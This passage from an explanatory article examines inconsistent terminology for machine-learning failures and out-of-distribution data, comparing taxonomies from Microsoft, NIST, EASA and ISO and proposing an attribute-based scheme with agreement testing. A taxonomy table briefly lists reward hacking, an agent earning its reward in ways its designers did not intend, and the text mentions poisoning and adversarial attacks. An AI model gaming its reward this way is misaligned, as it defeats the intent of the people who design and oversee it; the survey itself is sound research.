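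Other explanations fit the fall at least as well. The selection favours objects that are difficult for image models, and the comparison data exclude such objects. Some of the tested models also process images with a version of CLIP. Many of the objects are probably small or partly hidden, which would make them hard to see regardless of the training data.

The OODBench team anticipated part of this objection and compared their images with "hard samples". These are images from COCO that an object detector, YOLOv8, was unsure about, and the team considers them in-distribution. The table shows accuracy for four of the nine models they tested on COCO images:

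| Model | Comparison data | Hard samples, called in-distribution | Hard set, called OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 92.7% | 62.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.9% | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Gemini | 91.9% | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 82.5% | 70.5% |

The team emphasises that the OOD images hurt all the models by more similar amounts than the hard samples did, and takes this as a sign of a real distribution shift. But images that are difficult for two models could be similarly difficult for others without any such shift. Five of the nine models, including the first two in the table, also did worse on the supposedly in-distribution images than on the OOD ones, so even by the team's own classification, a large fall in performance cannot show that data are OOD.

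Performance also depends on the wording of the question. When the team asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's performance gap between the comparison data and the hard set shrank from 27.6 to 20.9 percentage points, although its training data and the images were the same.

With open models, researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by checking the training text and the performance separately. They could choose kinds of objects that are similar in size and visibility, some named in a model's training text and some not, and compare how well the model does on new images of each. If it did worse on the unnamed kinds, missing descriptions in training would be a plausible cause of the failures. If it did equally badly on both, the objects would probably just be hard to see.

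## How could a shared vocabulary for failure causes be built?

Several groups have proposed common names for failures and their causes. Some proposals sort failures, while others sort attacks, safety techniques or the scope of a study, so one can't simply replace another. Standards bodies have also defined terms such as "out-of-distribution", but their definitions disagree.

### What existing proposals classify

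Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, divide failures by intent. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted one vocabulary for developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers. In an intentional failure, an attacker tries to make the model err, recover private training data or steal the model. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They list 11 intentional kinds and six unintentional ones. The last column below is an interpretation:

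| Unintentional failure | Meaning | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | An agent earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend | The reward |
| Side effects | An agent disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | The consequences |
| Distributional shift | A system tested in one environment can't adapt to others | The environment |
| Natural adversarial example | A system misreads an unaltered input that turned up in a search for hard cases | How someone found the input |
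| Common corruption | A system can't handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images | The input |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | What the engineers left out |

The names overlap because they describe different things. If the cat-or-dog classifier fails in fog, the cause is a common corruption. If the engineers tested the classifier only in clear weather, the cause is also a distributional shift and incomplete testing. The ordinary dog (7) is a natural adversarial example if a researcher found it by searching for pictures the classifier gets wrong, but apparently not if the dog walked up to the door.

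The general definition doesn't fit the whole list either. It fits a robot that moves a box as instructed but knocks over a vase on the way, which is one of the examples given. It doesn't fit a model that labels a blurred image of a cat "dog", because that output is not formally correct in any sense.

The list has no entries for new classes, ambiguous inputs or accidental label errors. It does include poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data, but it has no name for the same contamination when it happens through carelessness. In one cited poisoning experiment, malicious examples at a rate of 8% changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner by about 75% for half of the patients.

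"Failure" here also covers more than outputs that are wrong for the task. For example, someone can steal a model by sending it ordinary queries and copying its answers, even if every answer is right.

Dividing failures by intent makes sense for security teams, who need to know whether they are dealing with an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process to use the taxonomy, so that engineers look for threats to a machine-learning system before releasing it. Siva Kumar and colleagues also note whether each attack breaks traditional rules about access, which matters to lawyers.

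The taxonomies of MISP, a platform for sharing information about security threats, include the 17 kinds as machine-readable tags for incident reports. In version 1, the tag for adversarial examples in the physical world, such as printed glasses that fool face recognition, has a description copied by mistake from another attack, in which someone repurposes a model for a different task. Two teams could therefore use this tag for different attacks if one goes by the name and the other by the description.

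Mohseni and colleagues published two classifications. One, which they call a taxonomy, sorts techniques by safety strategy: inherently safe design, better performance and robustness, or detection of errors during use. They offer it as a checklist that could help a designer notice, for example, that a system has robust training but no monitoring. The other sorts wrong predictions into generalisation, distributional and adversarial errors.

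Distributional error is hard to apply to a single failure because it is defined as the *increase* in the error rate when the test data no longer follow the training distribution. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of ordinary photographs wrong and 12% of dark ones. The distributional error is seven percentage points, but if the classifier gets 12 of 100 dark photographs wrong, nobody can say which seven of those mistakes are distributional.

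The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Mohseni and colleagues list ImageNet-A as a test of covariate shift, but describe it as unmodified ImageNet test images that leading classifiers get wrong. Their own definition of generalisation error would seem to cover these mistakes. Siva Kumar and colleagues would probably call the same images natural adversarial examples. Mohseni and colleagues mention noisy labels only as one influence on generalisation error.

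Farquhar and Gal's reporting template sorts claims about research. It isn't designed to diagnose a failure like the one with the ordinary dog, where nothing has shifted.

Another taxonomy, which Vassilev, Oprea and Hamin (2025) wrote for NIST, the American standards institute, covers only attacks. It sorts attacks on predictive and generative systems into types such as evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. NIST plans to update it every year.

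| Proposal | What it sorts | Main division | What has no category of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Failures, including theft of data or models | Attacker or no attacker | New classes, ambiguous inputs, accidental label errors |
| Mohseni and colleagues: errors | Wrong predictions | Same distribution, changed distribution or attack | Ambiguous inputs, changes in the right label, label errors |
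| Mohseni and colleagues: taxonomy | Safety techniques | Design, robustness or detection during use | Causes of failure |
| Farquhar and Gal | Shifts that a study considers | Four types of OOD data | Failures without a shift |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks | Predictive or generative system | Failures without an attacker |

### Do official definitions agree?

The European aviation safety agency defines "outlier" and "novelty" differently from any of the surveys. The glossary in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* compares both with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a system is designed for. Only "out of distribution" refers to the training data:

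- An outlier is outside the range of at least one ODD parameter.
- A novelty is inside the ODD as written, but would be outside it if the ODD had included a parameter that it lacks.
- Out-of-distribution data come from a different distribution than the training data.

A novelty in this sense reveals a gap in the specification. EASA's ODD can include each parameter's distribution as well as its range, but the definition of an outlier uses only the ranges.

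EASA adds that data collected at a different time, possibly under different conditions, are "likely" to be out of distribution. NIST's glossary entry for *out-of-distribution* is almost the same but omits "likely". It defines the term as data collected at a different time than the training data "and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment". Only the different time is required, so the definition, read literally, makes every photograph taken after training OOD. The entry comes from the report on attacks, where a loose definition may do little harm.

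Suppose the smart cat door still has the specification "one animal at a time, in daylight", and the camera takes three pictures on a sunny day after training:

| Photograph | Outlier (EASA) | Novelty (EASA) | Out of distribution (EASA) | Out-of-distribution (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | No | No | Likely | Yes |
| Cat beside a dog | Yes, because there are two animals | No | Likely | Yes |
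| Fox | No | Yes, if the specification should have limited the species | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary dog would not be OOD under any of the surveys' definitions, but it is under NIST's because of the date. The fox is not an outlier under EASA's definition, because it is one animal in daylight.

Official and academic definitions also conflict on whether out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are foreseeable. EASA defines robustness as maintaining performance under "all foreseeable conditions" and includes OOD cases among the adverse conditions a robust model has to handle. Mohseni and colleagues define OOD samples as lying beyond reasonably foreseeable shifts. An engineer who combined the two definitions would have to prepare for cases they could not reasonably foresee.

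ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) takes its AI definitions from another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, "unless in conflict with safety-specific definitions". This rule keeps the document consistent, but a word can still have a different meaning there than in ISO/IEC 22989.

The ISO document also classifies the root causes of errors separately from their effects on safety, so two errors with the same cause can differ in severity. Other schemes combine these classifications. The ISO document also covers random hardware errors, which neither Siva Kumar and colleagues nor Mohseni and colleagues include.

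### Why one tree of categories fails

In a tree, each failure ends up in exactly one place, so the categories must not overlap. But if someone sprays mist on the cat door's lens to get a dog inside, that is both an attack and a change in the images that leaves the correct label the same.

A tree that first divides failures by intent puts the mist with other attacks and ordinary fog somewhere else, even though the same training on foggy pictures might help with both. Mohseni and colleagues separate them this way, listing weather under covariate shift and deliberately chosen worst-case fog under attacks. Dividing failures first by what happened to the image would keep mist and fog together, but separate the mist from attacks that use a sticker or a mask. Neither order is right for everyone, but a tree that starts with intent can't classify the failure if nobody knows whether the mist was deliberate.

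A failure with several causes is also hard to classify. In the earlier hypothetical experiment with fluffy white dogs on sofas, correcting the training labels and balancing the backgrounds each reduced the errors. A tree with separate branches for label errors and spurious cues would force an engineer to record only one of the two causes.

Some researchers already describe inputs along several dimensions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* separates tasks with four dichotomies, and Wibowo and colleagues record what changed for a learning agent separately from when it changed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduced Syn-IS, an artificial dataset with 64 subsets of 5,000 generated images. Each image has one level for semantic shift and another for covariate shift. An infrared fox could be far from the training data on both scales, and a blurred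 cat only on the covariate scale. These levels don't measure whether a particular classifier gets an image right, so a description of failures needs at least one more dimension.

### A description by separate attributes

The scheme below is a synthesis made here from these proposals, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It describes a failure, or a test for one, by answering five questions:

| Attribute | Question | Possible answers |
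|---|---|---|
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | A named training set, a list of labels, a specification |
| Change | What differs from the reference? | Nothing, the appearance of known classes, class proportions, the right label, a new class |
| Place of the cause | Where did the problem arise? | Nature, an attacker, annotation, the model, unknown |
| Output | Was it wrong for the intended task? | Yes, no, disputed |
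| Response | What should the system do with such inputs? | Generalise, reject, report, learn |

"Nature" means anything that nobody arranged, such as weather, a worn camera or a passing fox. "Annotation" covers both wrong labels and a list of labels that doesn't suit the inputs. A system generalises if it gives the right output anyway, rejects if it withholds the output, reports if it alerts someone, and learns if it uses the input for later training. It can do more than one of these.

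Questions about the change and the output need separate answers because a familiar input can produce an error and an unfamiliar one can be harmless. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and describe disagreement about its purpose. Earlier researchers tried to detect new classes, while more recent ones argue for detecting failures, which can also occur when the classes stay the same. In this scheme, detecting new classes depends on the change, and detecting failures depends on the output.

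Separate attributes also need fewer names than a tree. If we leave out the reference and "unknown", the table has 16 answers: five for the change, four for the place of the cause, three for the output and four for the response. A tree that split on those four attributes in turn would need up to 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 end points, even if each failure had only one answer per attribute. Many would be impossible or useless, but somebody would have to decide which to drop.

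#### The eight inputs again

In the table, the reference is the set of ordinary pet photographs used for training, and the intended task is to name the animal. The responses are what a typical owner might want.

| Input | Change | Place of the cause | Output wrong? | Response wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blurred cat | Appearance | Nature | Yes | Generalise, or reject if the blur is severe |
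| 2. Dog of an unfamiliar breed | Appearance | Nature | Yes | Generalise and learn |
| 3. Fox | New class | Nature | Yes | Reject |
| 4. Airplane | New class | Nature | Yes | Reject |
| 5. Cat beside a dog | Nothing | Annotation, because the list allows only one label | Disputed | Report both animals |
| 6. Altered cat | Appearance | Attacker | Yes | Generalise and report |
| 7. Ordinary dog | Nothing | Model or annotation, until someone investigates | Yes | Generalise |
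| 8. Odd photograph of a dog | Appearance | None, because the output was right | No | Generalise |

The table lists "model" as a cause only when nothing outside the model differs from the reference. A better model would have coped with the blur and the attack, so "model" could be added to most rows, but then it would not help distinguish one failure from another. If an experiment shows that several causes contributed, the record should list them all.

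The scheme removes some earlier conflicts. Ruff and colleagues could call the blurred cat an anomaly, while under the label rule it was not OOD. Both sides can accept that the cat's appearance changed and its class did not. They still disagree about how the system should respond, but its owner can settle that. A benchmark can then score an alarm for a blurred cat as correct if the system should reject the image, and as a false alarm if the classifier should generalise to it.

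Researchers also disagree about whether an attack is a kind of covariate shift. This scheme records both that the altered cat image has a changed appearance and that an attacker caused the change, so researchers don't have to choose between the two descriptions.

Hodge and colleagues and Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" in conflicting senses. The scheme replaces it with "class proportions", "the right label" and "a new class". If foxes arrive, a maintainer who reads "a new class" is less likely to correct for changed proportions than one who reads "semantic shift".

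Recording the output and the change separately also makes it harder to argue in a circle, calling data OOD because a model fails on it and then blaming the failure on the data being OOD. If GPT-4o answers questions about certain images badly, that describes only the output. Describing the change requires separate evidence of how the images differ from a stated reference.

Other disagreements remain. The scheme doesn't specify how much blur counts as a change, although graded levels like those in Syn-IS could help. If a picture is too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows, people will still disagree about whether the output is wrong. Whether the fox counts as a failure still depends on the task. The scheme doesn't cover a stolen model if its outputs were right, so security teams would still need their own list.

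### How to test a vocabulary

A vocabulary is of little use if two people use it to classify the same failures differently. One way to test this is to have several people independently classify the same failure reports using written definitions, then measure how often they agree.

Raw agreement can mislead, because coders sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

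where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Suppose two coders decide whether the cause of each of 100 failures lies in nature or in the model:

| | Coder B: nature | Coder B: model |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: nature** | 40 | 10 |
| **Coder A: model** | 10 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 failures, so p_o is 0.8. Each coder chooses each answer half the time, so they would both say "nature" by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say "model" in another 25%. This makes p_e 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The coders achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

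Now suppose that nearly all the failures look like accidents of nature, and each coder says "nature" 90 times. Both say it for the same 80 failures, and each says it alone for another 10. They again agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. The coders never agree that a failure came from the model, and a reader given only the 80% figure couldn't tell.

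Kappa estimates are also imprecise in small samples. With 100 failures, a kappa of 0.6 has an approximate 95% range of 0.44 to 0.76, and with only the eight invented inputs, kappa would be almost meaningless. A reliable comparison of vocabularies would therefore need hundreds of failures.

Experimenters should calculate kappa separately for each attribute, since coders might agree about the change but not the cause. Where a failure can have several causes, experimenters can treat each one as a yes-or-no question, such as "Did an attacker contribute?". The coders should come from different fields. Two people from the same laboratory might agree because they share habits that aren't in the written definitions.

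High agreement doesn't show that a vocabulary is useful. Coders using only two broad categories might nearly always agree but learn very little. Agreement between dictionary writers also rose when Philippov and colleagues merged similar word meanings, but merging removed distinctions that some users might need.

Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right either. Both coders could blame the model for the error on the ordinary dog when wrong training labels caused it. Researchers can check for this by planting causes, for example by mislabelling some training photographs, blurring some test photographs and attacking others. They could then compare the coders' answers with the causes they planted.

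The study behind the Microsoft taxonomy shows why such tests matter. Siva Kumar and colleagues consulted teams across Microsoft and 23 external partners, and found that developers and lawyers often mistook machine-learning failures for traditional attacks such as data theft. They revised the taxonomy in response, but did not report how often two people would classify a failure the same way.

### Objections to a shared vocabulary

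People who record failures often don't know the causes. The owner of the cat door may see only that a dog got in, and finding out why could require retraining the classifier several times. This is a serious objection to any scheme that makes people choose a cause. If the output and the cause are separate attributes, someone can record the wrong output and leave the cause unknown until there is evidence. But many researchers know what changed, because they themselves blurred the images or left out the classes.

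A system can also respond sensibly without a diagnosis. One example in EASA's guidance is a system that tells air traffic controllers how far apart landing aircraft should be. Its developers divided the test data by factors such as wind, runway, aircraft type and airline. The system uses machine learning only for groups in which the measured error rate is low enough and the upper end of its confidence interval is not much higher. For all other groups, it uses a more conservative method without machine learning. The choice of method is the same whether a group fails these criteria because of a data shift, a weakness of the model or too few flights to be sure.

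But if the cause is "unknown" in most records, they won't help anyone decide which causes to work on first. The scheme will probably be more useful for benchmarks than for logs from systems in use.

Another objection is that a new vocabulary adds one more meaning to words that already have several. For example, *Frouros* (2022), which describes software for detecting changes in data, notes that there has been little consensus on the terms. It takes its definition of "concept drift" from one paper and its approach to "dataset shift" from another, then renames dataset shift "data drift" because related software already used that name. But "dataset shift" usually means any change in the joint distribution, while "data drift" in *Frouros* means a change in P(X) alone, so a reader who treats the two as synonyms will be wrong.

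New umbrella terms are especially risky because people can stretch them to cover whatever their method does. To reduce this risk, the scheme uses descriptions such as "new classes" and "photographs taken at night", which readers can understand without looking up a definition. This only partly solves the problem, because words such as "nature" and "report" could also acquire private meanings, and the copying mistake in the MISP file shows that a published definition can change by accident.

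The best-supported objection to a shared vocabulary is that research fields have little reason to adopt each other's words. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) observes that new terms and new kinds of drift kept appearing after Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed standard names in 2012. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues compiled a glossary for NIST, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023), but in April 2026 Dario and colleagues still found "a continuum of interpretations" of OOD. A researcher who uses an unfamiliar term may also lose readers who search for the familiar one.

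A shared vocabulary is easier to establish when an organisation has authority over the people who use it. Microsoft could change its engineers' procedures, and EASA can ask applicants to define the parameters of an ODD before it approves a system. Nobody has that authority over machine-learning research as a whole, although conferences and benchmark maintainers can set rules for their own submissions. Asking researchers to add a description is therefore more realistic than asking them to give up a familiar word.

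### Cheap steps for papers and benchmarks

The cheapest step is to name the reference and the tested causes in the abstract. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* already calls for an explicit definition of OOD whenever researchers evaluate detection methods. An abstract that now says "our method improves OOD detection" could say:

> For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, our method better separates ordinary test images from house numbers. We did not test corrupted images or attacks.

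This takes about two lines, and the paper can keep "OOD detection" in its title so that people searching for the term find it. Stating which kinds of input were not tested matters because Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that detectors don't reliably work on kinds other than those they were tested on.

Benchmark maintainers could publish a short record with every dataset. For a hypothetical set of fox photographs, it might look like this:

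| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | 20,000 daytime photographs of cats and dogs |
| Change | A new class, with the same camera and lighting |
| Place of the cause | Nature |
| What counts as an error | Accepting a fox as a cat or a dog |
| Response wanted | Reject |
| Known exceptions | 12 photographs also show a dog |

Maintainers already know most of this when they collect the images. The field for exceptions would have helped with Tiny-ImageNet, because tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers counted its images of familiar animals as unknown. A machine-readable copy of the record would let researchers find every benchmark that tests a particular cause, whatever its title.

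Benchmarks that combine several causes should also give a score for each one, as BROAD does. An average can hide the fact that a method does worse than chance on one cause. If a paper reports only the average, its reviewers can ask for the separate scores, which the experimenters normally already have.
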